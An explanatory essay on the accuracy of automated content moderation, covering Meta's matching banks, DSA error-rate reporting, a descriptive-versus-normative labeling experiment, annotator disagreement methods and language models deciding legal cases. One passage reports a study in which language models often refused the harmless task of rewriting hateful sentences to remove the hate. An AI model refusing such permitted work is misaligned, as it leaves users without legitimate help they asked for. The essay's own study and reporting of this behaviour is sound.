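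The bank removed every other copy it matched. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals, or 98 percent. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the image in the bank, so the software kept removing other copies. Rejecting the other appeals was also a mistake, since all the posts contained the same permitted cartoon. The Colombian user's appeal failed because the reviewer decided the cartoon broke a different policy, on incitement to violence.

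Meta had a system for detecting such problems, and the number of successful appeals triggered an alert to its engineers. But a month later, when the Board took up the case, nobody had removed the image from the bank. The Board knows how many posts Meta removed in total but could not publish the figure, because Meta objected that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its banks. After the decision, Meta began testing a "hygiene sweep," which uses appeals to find bad entries, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*.

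### What the filters miss

The same reliance on surface features makes filters miss a lot of real hostility. One HateCheck test used insults with no slur or threat, such as saying a group belongs in a zoo. Perspective caught 85 percent of these and the two BERT classifiers caught 71 and 61 percent, all below their rates for plain hatred. SiftNinja caught none. When letters were replaced with digits, as in "sh1t," Perspective's rate fell to 68 percent and both BERT classifiers fell below half.

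People who want to evade a filter can also invent a code. In 2016, after Google had announced research on detecting abuse, users of the message board 4chan started calling black people "Googles" and Jews "Skypes." A filter that blocked these words would have blocked many conversations about software. Matching systems can be evaded too. In the first 24 hours after the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook's software stopped about 1.2 million copies of the gunman's video at upload, but another 300,000 got through, many of them after people edited or re-recorded the footage.

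Classifiers do worst in languages for which developers have few labelled examples. In 2018, while Myanmar's army was driving out the Rohingya minority, Reuters found a Burmese Facebook post that used a slur for the Rohingya and called for killing all of them. Facebook's translation tool translated it as a remark about not having a rainbow in Myanmar. A moderator who relied on the translation would have left the post up.

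Tests for these languages have also been slow to appear. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the English test to ten other languages, including Arabic and Mandarin. It left out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents of the English examples.

### Language models on the same distinctions

Published tests only partly support the expectation that general language models handle context better than hate speech classifiers, which were trained on far less quotation, irony and dialect. The models tested are older than those available in late 2026. Kristina Gligorić and colleagues reported in 2024 that then-recent language models still failed to distinguish mentioning hate speech from using it, and therefore flagged posts that argued against it. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced these errors. Correcting a BERT classifier would have been harder,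 because its developers would have had to collect new examples and retrain it.

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), by Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes, compared seven moderation systems on more than a million artificial sentences, some of which put a slur into a friendly statement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation system from the French company Mistral treated slurs as harmful almost regardless of the rest of the sentence, while other models gave more weight to the context. So some models now make this error less often, though even people find a friendly sentence with a slur hard to judge without knowing who wrote it. The systems also differed widely in which target groups they protected.

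The evidence on dialect is less encouraging. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models matching texts in African American English and standard English. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to the speakers of African American English and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. The study did not test moderation, but a model with these associations could easily judge the same remark more harshly in African American English than in standard English.

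Language models also confuse use with mention when they answer requests. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models on the harmless task of rewriting hateful sentences to remove the hate. The models often refused, particularly when the original was very toxic or attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. Refusals fell substantially when the English sentences were translated into Chinese, rewritten in Chinese and translated back. The request was equally harmless in both languages, so the models were probably reacting to the wording of the sentence more than to what the user wanted.

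Meta has reported much larger gains from its own use of language models, though mostly on other problems. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that new systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. It also reports that the systems recognize regional code words and slang, and that they cover the languages of 98 percent of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. If that coverage holds up, the long neglect of smaller languages is the error that has shrunk most. But Meta gives no error rates by language there, so wider coverage may not mean accurate judgment in every language.

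### Meta raises its thresholds

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would remove less content, under the slogan "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes." Its software would keep searching for illegal and severe violations, but for milder ones Meta would mostly wait for user reports. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. By the threshold rule, a company that requires more confidence before it acts is treating wrongful removals as worse, relative to missed violations, than it did before.

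Meta estimated that 10 to 20 percent of its removals in December 2024 were mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks. It was removing millions of items a day at the time. By the end of March 2025, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported a reduction of more than 75 percent.

A drop in mistakes is weak evidence of better judgment, because a filter that drops half its removals at random also makes about half as many mistakes. Meta's automatic removals of harmful content fell by about half, from 35 million in the six months before it reduced moderation to 17.2 million in the six months after, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). Suppose 15 of every 100 removals were wrong before the change, and the filter now makes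 49 removals for every 100 it made then. If mistakes had only halved, 7.5 of the 49 would be wrong, still about 15 percent. With a 75 percent reduction in mistakes, fewer than 4 would be wrong, or about 8 percent. The filter's remaining decisions therefore probably became more accurate.

By the same arithmetic, correct removals fall from 85 to about 45, so Meta gave up about 40 correct removals to avoid 11 wrong ones, or between three and four for each. This estimate is rough because it combines American figures with a total that probably covers more countries. Meta may also have removed some of the 40 later, after users reported them, and others may no longer have counted as violations, because Meta loosened its hate speech policy at the same time.

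Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) later put global precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. In the last quarter of that year, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram by the middle of 2026. The share of removals that were wrong has more than halved since December 2024 if it was then 20 percent, the top of the old range, but has hardly moved if it was 10 percent, the bottom.

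Meta tracks missed violations through prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to violating content. It described prevalence as largely unchanged in most areas after January 2025. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and its work to reduce mistakes |
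| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta also reported a rise in the second quarter of 2025, which it attributed directly to its changes to reduce mistakes. Each explanation is plausible, but prevalence is about three times as high as before the change, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase the higher thresholds caused. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose much less at first, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent. Adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent in the first half of 2026, which Meta credits to language models.

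Critics see a much worse outcome. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, collected nearly eight million Facebook comments addressed to 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Its headline finding was that threats of violence had quadrupled. But Meta had also begun recommending more political content, and the number of comments in the sample grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Dividing by these totals changes the picture:

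| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 100,000 comments before | Per 100,000 comments after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 82 | 136 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 314 | 536 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 714 | 713 |

Threats and hate became about 70 percent more common per comment, while harassment did not become more common. The counts matter to a politician who has to read four times as many threats, but the rates are better evidence about moderation. They suggest that the higher thresholds had an effect, though a much smaller one than the headline counts suggest. Even the rates don't isolate that effect, because the new policy and the new audience for political posts arrived at the same time.

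The researchers sorted the comments with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, and report an accuracy of about 79 percent after checking by hand. This is presumably the share of flagged comments that were really abusive. The models flagged only about 1 percent of all comments, so if they had been wrong about 21 percent of them all, they would almost certainly have missed an enormous amount of abuse. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, found a nearly fivefold rise in antisemitic harassment on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress in early 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post (2025).

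Meta questioned the center's conclusions and said its own data showed that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025. Both claims could be true, since comments on politicians' pages are a tiny part of what people view on Facebook. Meta also measures prevalence against its current policy, so remarks it now permits don't count as hate speech. Ynetnews adds that many of the comments the center had highlighted reportedly disappeared shortly before the study came out.

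### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Since July 2025 they have had to report accuracy, precision and recall in a common template. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, and recall is the share of violations that the system catches.

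Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025. Most platforms reported nearly perfect results. The figures are hard to compare, because they depend on the base rate in whatever set of posts a platform used for testing. If the three figures come from one set, they reveal its base rate. Write A for accuracy, P for precision, R for recall and b for the base rate. Missed violations make up b(1 − R) of the set, and wrongly flagged items make up bR(1/P − 1). Together these are all the errors, so

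1 − A = b(1 + R/P − 2R), and b = (1 − A) / (1 + R/P − 2R).

The last column of this table applies the formula to the reported figures:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
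| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145%, which is impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

Facebook could report perfect accuracy while missing nearly half of all violations, because violations are so rare that a system is almost always right to leave a post alone. Shenkman and colleagues had warned in 2021 that a system for finding terrorist propaganda can be 99.9 percent accurate if it labels everything harmless. TikTok seems to have tested its system on posts that were nearly all violations, perhaps ones it had already flagged. Its lower accuracy therefore doesn't mean its filter is worse than Facebook's. Snapchat's three figures cannot describe a single set of posts, so Snapchat must have calculated them on different sets or averaged them in some way.

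Taken literally, YouTube's recall figure means that its software catches one or two of every thousand violations. YouTube probably counted something different from the other platforms, since such low recall is hard to reconcile with the roughly 30 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative in the same half-year. Meta's figures also differ between reports. Instagram's precision was 97 percent in the EU report but a little over 87 percent in Meta's global report for the third quarter. The gap may exist because the first figure covers automated removals in the EU and the second covers all removals worldwide, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different idea of how often Instagram is wrong.

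The law also requires platforms to break the figures down by official language, which would show whether filters still do worse in smaller languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Trujillo and colleagues found that even the counts of decisions often conflict, although the European Commission says the common format makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. YouTube reported about 30 million actions but had filed only about 170,000 matching entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions.

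Neither the law nor the template defines what a platform should check its decisions against. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that a platform could have experts re-review a random sample of removals, or count as correct every removal that no appeal has overturned. The second method costs almost nothing, and the platform can improve its score by granting fewer appeals. YouTube's statistics on Content ID disputes have the same flaw.

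Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, argue that successful appeals still provide a minimum estimate of the error rate. Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3 percent of its removals will be wrong, then makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 on appeal. By its own account, at least 4.7 percent of the removals were wrong, even if the people who appeal are not typical. The platform has broken its promise unless more than 36 percent of those reversals were themselves mistakes.

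In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions, and platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, or nearly 50 million. Outside bodies that hear disputes under the act overturned 52 percent of the decisions in the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, though they had reviewed only a little over 1,800 disputes. The act does not require platforms to set a target, so none of these figures can show that a platform missed one. Agarwal and colleagues propose requiring platforms to set targets, but acknowledge that platforms would then be tempted to choose ones they were sure to meet.

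## An experiment on training labels: judging facts and judging violations

A speech classifier learns to reproduce the labels on its training examples, so the question its developers ask the labelers affects what it learns. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared two such questions. Developers who want to enforce a rule can ask people whether an item has the features the rule prohibits, then infer from the answers whether it breaks the rule. This produces descriptive labels. Or they can show people the rule and ask whether the item breaks it, which produces normative labels. People found fewer violations when they were shown the rule, though logically the two methods should give the same results. Models trained on descriptive labels flagged more violations than the people who were shown the rule.

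### Four codes and two questions

Balagopalan and colleagues wrote four codes, based on real dress codes, school meal policies, pet policies and forum guidelines. An item breaks a code if it has any one of three features:

| Code | Prohibited features | Extra violations in the descriptive labels, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dress | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
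| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Apartment pets | A dog that is large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking | 15 to 20 points |
| Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

For each code, the researchers took 2,000 photographs or comments from existing collections, choosing ones that arguably had at least one of the features. They recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Twenty people judged each item in each version of the task.

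People in the descriptive group never saw the code. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted any yes as a violation. People in the normative group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

Suppose the item is a shaggy dog somewhat bigger than a spaniel. In the descriptive group, 8 of the 20 people call it large, 6 say it is badly groomed and 1 thinks it looks aggressive. Three people tick two features, so 12 people tick at least one, and the descriptive label is 60 percent. In the normative group, 8 of 20 people say the dog breaks the code, so the normative label is 40 percent. A landlord who follows the majority would reject the dog based on the descriptive label and accept it based on the normative one. A landlord who took a vote on each feature before applying the code would also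 accept the dog, because no feature has a majority.

These numbers are invented, but a gap of 20 points is only slightly larger than the average for pets. The groups differed, in either direction, by about 10 points on the average outfit or comment and by up to 20 on the average meal or dog. Chance inflates these absolute gaps. Two groups of 20 people from the same crowd would typically differ by about 10 points on an item that 80 percent of the crowd considers a violation. The averages in the table are better evidence because they keep the direction of each difference, so chance differences mostly cancel out over 2,000 items. They show a substantial effect for meals and pets and a modest one for clothes and comments.

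The researchers also tested each item separately and found that the groups differed significantly on 37.8 percent of the meals. The share rose to 63.3 percent among contested meals, those on which at least a fifth of the descriptive group disagreed with the rest. These shares are high for a test that detects only large gaps. When opinion is close to evenly split, about seven of the 20 people have to differ, so the difference on the invented dog would not be significant. Comments were an exception, with significant differences on only 3.5 percent, no more than chance could produce at the 5 percent cutoff the researchers used.

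Someone who reads a dress code knows that the clothes are for an office or a school, where skin exposure that is unremarkable at a party may count as high. To find out whether this extra information explained the gap, Balagopalan and colleagues asked more people the descriptive questions and told them what the answers were for. For pets, the purpose was to identify dogs that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces." The gap remained, and for meals and pets the context made no significant difference to the descriptive labels. For comments, it increased the share of items with significantly different descriptive and normative labels from about 4 percent to 10 percent.

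### What models learned from the labels

The researchers then trained models on each set of labels. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the photographs and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. Each model learned to predict both the violation and the three features. The researchers tested each model by comparing its predictions on new items with normative labels.

They kept all 20 answers about each item instead of reducing them to one. A model trained on the descriptive labels would therefore learn to score dogs like the shaggy one at about 0.6, while one trained on the normative labels would score them at about 0.4. With a cutoff of 0.5, the descriptive model flags the dog. This counts as a false positive because most people who read the code would have accepted the dog.

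Under all four codes, the descriptive models had higher false positive rates and lower accuracy. To gauge the loss of accuracy, Balagopalan and colleagues damaged the normative training data until models trained on it did as badly as the descriptive ones. They had to add noise to 20 to 40 percent of the labels, or remove 50 to 95 percent of the data. For comments, switching from descriptive to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, while switching from ALBERT to the larger BERT improved it by 2.1 percent. But the comment results varied a lot between training runs, and not every statistical test on them found a significant difference.

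Normative labels need not be expensive. The researchers paid slightly more for them because the task took longer. But all the labels in the experiment, including those for the context control, cost about $24,000 before tax, or about five cents for each person's judgment of an item. The practical advantage of descriptive labels is that a developer can reuse them. If the building's rules no longer cover grooming, the developer can drop that feature and recalculate, whereas the normative labels would be out of date.

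A developer who has only descriptive labels might raise the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 to make the model more lenient. This should remove some false positives, but it can't fully correct for the labels, because the gap between descriptive and normative labels varies from item to item. Two dogs with the same descriptive label can have quite different normative labels. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest further training on normative labels, or at least testing on them, so that a buyer knows how harsh a model is.

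### Why people found fewer violations

Some obvious explanations for the gap failed. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it broke the code, made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict. Demographic differences between the groups did not explain the gap either.

Another possible explanation is that people who judge three features have three chances to say yes by mistake. If the chance of a mistake is 10 percent for each feature, then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent of people, will record a violation where there is none. But this doesn't explain why the descriptive group also said yes more often to 11 of the 12 individual features. That comparison is not quite fair, because people in the normative group who had found no violation had little reason to mark any features. The test of question order is stronger evidence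 against the explanation, because people who knew the code and judged the features first still found about as few violations as people who gave their verdict first.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm somebody. Calling a medium-sized dog large is harmless in a description, but the dog's owner could lose an apartment if the same mistake led to a finding that the dog broke a rule. By the threshold rule, someone who thinks a wrong accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation should find a violation only if it is more than two thirds likely. Someone 60 percent sure the dog counts as large would then tick "large" in the descriptive task and find no violation in the normative one.

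This explanation fits the direction of the gap, but not how its size varied across the codes. The gap was smallest for clothes and comments, where the labeler is judging what a particular person wore or wrote, and largest for meals and pets, where nobody is directly accused. Perhaps clothes and comments left less room for doubt, since it is easier to tell whether a shirt has a slogan than whether a meal has a lot of fried food. A better test, which the experiment did not include, would keep the same dog and vary the penalty from a warning to eviction.

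People may also read a rule in light of its purpose. If a building bans large dogs because they need space, a tenant might reasonably make an exception for a placid greyhound. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that a rule's text and purpose both affect whether language models consider it broken, much as they do for people. But in the context control, people were told what the pet questions were for, and their answers hardly changed.

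Some of the effect may have little to do with norms. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) notes that survey respondents answer differently depending on whether they are asked if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements, and that splitting a hate speech labeling task over two screens changes the labels. So any two versions of a task may produce somewhat different labels, though this doesn't explain why the descriptive labels were harsher under all four codes.

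### How far the result extends

What counts as a false positive depends on whose judgment is treated as correct. Balagopalan and colleagues use the normative group's answer because they want a model to reproduce human judgment. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether people should settle the facts and then apply the rule, or reach a verdict and then give reasons for it. Courts often do the latter, since a jury usually reports only guilty or not guilty. A school that wanted a strict meal policy might prefer the descriptive labels and consider the normative group too lenient.

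The labelers were untrained crowd workers who applied invented codes and were not accountable to anyone for their judgments. A building manager who hears from both the dog's owner and the neighbors might be more lenient or stricter. The researchers also chose arguable items, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample, where most items are clear.

It is also uncertain how often developers make this mistake. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that training on factual labels is standard practice, and cite a system for checking clothing on construction sites and another for supervising online exams. But they found no public example of a system that makes normative judgments from factual labels alone, because companies rarely disclose how they collect labels.

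The codes were also much simpler than fair use. Each listed three features, any one of which was enough for a violation. Fair use has no such formula for combining its four factors, so a developer who collected descriptive labels for each factor would still need someone to judge whether the use was fair overall.

### Language models in place of the labelers

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with language models as the labelers. The closest study, *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026), found an effect in the opposite direction. Kim, Kwack and colleagues had Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, check images against Meta's content policies. When they gave it the full policies and asked for violations directly, it wrongly reported a violation in 12.1 percent of cases. They then broke each policy into small factual questions,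 such as whether a certain object is in the picture, and had a program combine the answers. Wrongly reported violations fell to 2 percent overall, and from 40.1 to 3 percent for the hateful conduct policy.

Kim and colleagues attribute the original errors partly to the wording of the policies, which seems to bias the model towards finding violations. So a rule made people in the experiment more lenient but may make a model harsher. But the factual version also used separate software to detect objects and read text, so the question wasn't the only change. How the program combined the answers may also matter. Under Balagopalan and colleagues' codes, any one feature was enough for a violation, while Kim and colleagues' program could also require several features together or make exceptions. If each of three checks has an independent 10 percent chance of a false yes, a rule that needs only one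 yes will wrongly find a violation 27 percent of the time, and a rule that needs all three will do so 0.1 percent of the time.

Their method also lets a developer update a rule without new training data, but the old factual questions may not fit the new rule. Until 2022, British rules barred gambling advertisements that appealed more to children than to adults. The revised rules bar any that appeal strongly to children, regardless of their appeal to adults, so judging a casino's cartoon mascot required a different factual question.

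Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four language models one moderation criterion at a time and compared their judgments with descriptive labels. To produce the labels, another model scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive wording and step-by-step instructions, and a formula used the scores to determine which texts were violations. On comments from the collection that Balagopalan and colleagues had used, the four models agreed with these labels only 57 to 63 percent of the time when the criterion was offensive wording. They flagged too many comments, often ones where the offensive word was mild, joking or quoted. When the criterion was the writer's intent, they missed 38 to 75 percent of the violations. Asking a model directly about a violation therefore doesn't make it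 lenient in general.

Models were also stricter than people in other comparisons. In *The Culture Within* (2026), people and two language models judged whether a text conformed to a documented cultural norm, given the same information and choice of labels. People said it did 59 percent of the time, and the models 49 percent. When they disagreed, the model was stricter about 86 percent of the time. *Outraged AI* (2025) found that models punished unfair splits of money more often than people did, and were less deterred when punishing cost them more. That cost fell on the punisher, so the result doesn't show how models weigh harm to someone wrongly accused. These studies suggest that developers can't reproduce people's leniency just by asking a model the normative question. They still need labels from people, at least to test the model.

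### When labelers split 60 to 40

Whichever question a developer asks, people will disagree about some items. Suppose a forum bans negative comments about religion, and someone posts a joke about a religion's fasting rules. Of 100 labelers, 40 say the joke breaks the policy and 60 say it doesn't.

Developers have usually taken a majority vote. The joke gets the label "permitted," and the 40 objections disappear from the training data. If the developer keeps every vote instead, a model trained in the usual way learns the split. Standard training chooses the score q that minimizes

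−0.4 log q − 0.6 log(1 − q),

and the minimum is at q = 0.4. With the majority label, the loss is −log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0, so the model learns to be certain that the joke is fine.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that developers should decide in advance whether they want to survey people's opinions or enforce one policy. (They call surveying opinions "descriptive" annotation, which is a different sense of the word from the one above.) They had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets:

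| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A question about whether they personally felt the tweet was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 73.9 percent, but a kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67 percent. Telling people to apply criteria helped only once they had detailed guidelines.

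A forum that takes this approach treats the split over the joke as a gap in its guidelines. It might specify that users may mock a religious practice but not the people who follow it, then ask the labelers again. Perhaps 95 of 100 now say that the joke is permitted. The labels are more consistent because the forum has in effect replaced part of a standard with a rule. This high agreement shows that labelers are following the guidelines, but the guidelines may still be bad, and the 40 people who objected may still think that the joke should come down.

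A forum that surveys opinions keeps the 40 percent who see a violation in its results and has to choose a threshold for removal, such as objections from more than 30 percent of people or from more than half. But the share of people who see a violation is not the probability that there is one. Suppose the question had a correct answer, each labeler independently had a 60 percent chance of getting it right, and a violation was as likely as not beforehand. If 60 of 100 labelers then voted "permitted," that answer would be 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely to be correct as "violation."

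The right interpretation depends on the labelers' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues this about the people whose ratings train language models. If they stand in for the designers, the designers can overrule them. If they provide evidence about a fact, a majority vote may be the best summary. If they provide evidence about a community's standards, the percentage is what the developer wants to know. Labelers might also have authority to settle the question, as a small legislature would. Coyne thinks that they would then have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and that choosing a voting rule would require a moral argument.

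Jury learning lets the developer choose whose votes count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, object that knowing how many people disagree doesn't tell a developer who they are. Their system learns to predict how each labeler would judge a new comment, much as a film site predicts a customer's ratings. The developer then allots jury seats to people with chosen characteristics. The system repeatedly draws labelers who match those characteristics, predicts their votes and combines the results.

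Suppose that a fifth of the labelers belong to the religion in the joke, that 80 percent of them see a violation, and that 30 percent of the others do. That gives the original 40 percent:

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4.

If the developer gives members of the religion half the seats, the expected share becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, and the joke is removed. When Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries, the moderators picked 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as a large existing dataset in effect included. The new juries changed 14 percent of the system's decisions.

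Jury learning makes the choice of whose judgments count visible, but it doesn't justify that choice. A moderator could just as easily leave members of the religion off the jury. When they are a fifth of the labelers but get half the seats, the jury isn't a representative sample, so its authority needs another justification, for instance that members of the religion are better judges of whether the joke demeans them.

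Later work has mostly improved the predictions. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a system that matched or beat jury learning on every dataset tested. Its advantage was largest on safety ratings, where people agreed least. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement, in which teams predicted both how labelers would split on an item and what each labeler would answer. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team gave a language model examples of a labeler's earlier answers and had it predict new ones. Adding up these predictions gave competitive estimates of the split without training a separate model for each person.

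Other systems use "jury" to mean something different. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) forms its jury from the language models likely to be most reliable on a given item and gives the more reliable ones more weight. This makes sense if the joke has a correct label, but it doesn't help a forum decide whether believers should have more say. Several models also don't amount to several people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the value of nine model judges at about two independent votes, because their errors are correlated. By the usual formula for correlated votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), an average correlation r of 0.44 reduces nine votes to two.

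A single model can also estimate how people would split, but its accuracy depends on how it is asked and trained. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested models on posts and chatbot answers that several people had labeled. Asking a model what percentage of people would say yes worked much better than asking it for a verdict ten times and counting the answers, which fits other evidence that models' answers vary too little. On the most disputed items, where at least a third of people were in the minority, models trained to reason on problems with one correct answer came closer to the human split than comparable ordinary models in only 18 percent of comparisons.

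Ni and colleagues used two measures because either can mislead on its own. For the joke, the variance of people's votes is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. A model that predicts 60 percent objections instead of 40 gets the same variance but the wrong majority. That mistake shows up in the distance between the two percentages. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, and *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) reports that with better prompts, models predict the variability of human judgments relatively well.

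All of these methods depend on labels that people gave independently. To save money, many developers now show labelers a model's answer and ask them to review it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 labelers in which such suggestions changed the distribution of labels on subjective tasks. If a model had first called the joke harmless, fewer than 40 people might have objected, and the developer would have mistaken the model's influence for public opinion.

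## Language models asked to apply legal standards

A speech classifier needs labeled examples before it can judge anything, but anyone can describe a case to a general language model and ask for a decision. Since about 2024, legal scholars have done this many thousands of times, sometimes with the same case files that earlier researchers had given to real judges. The models mostly followed the letter of the law more closely than judges did, and their answers varied less than people's. Lawyers use the term formalism for deciding by the letter of the law without regard to fairness or sympathy. They have argued for a century about whether formalism is a fault in judges, and they now argue about whether it is a fault in machines.

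Some judges already consult language models. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, cites surveys suggesting that most federal judges use AI tools in some way. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer did not decide the case. The American Arbitration Association, which handles private disputes, has developed a platform for AI-driven arbitration.

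### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The case was real, but the researchers wrote the briefs. Each judge read one of four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, in ways irrelevant to the legal question, and whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision. The defendant's character influenced the judges' decisions, and the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character.

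In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. Law students had behaved the same way in an earlier run.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. Neither worked. According to their post *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Claude drafted and they edited, GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts but dismiss them as legally irrelevant. The post concludes that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a tendency that persists across a few prompts might still disappear with different training.

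The experiment is also weaker evidence about judges than its fame suggests, because only about eight judges read each version and the precedent was weak enough that a judge could reasonably set it aside.

### A car accident under a rule and under a standard

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, tested whether judges follow the law more closely when it is a rule than when it is a standard. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. In some versions of the case, the parties lived in Kansas and had the accident in Nebraska, and in others the states were switched. The versions also differed in which party was more sympathetic and whether the judge was sitting in Wyoming or South Dakota.

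Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard, under which judges apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. If two Nebraskans collide in Kansas, Kansas law applies under the Wyoming rule. Nebraska law usually applies under the South Dakota standard, because the drivers' shared home state tends to count for more than the place of the accident.

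The judges chose the legally correct state 52 percent of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing between the two states. They may have done somewhat better under the rule, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The more sympathetic party did not do better this time, although a summary of the study that Lutzi posted in 2023 mentions some bias towards plaintiffs. It also mentions that judges who should have applied the South Dakota standard tended to decide by the place of the accident instead, so human judges, like machines, can turn a standard into a rule.

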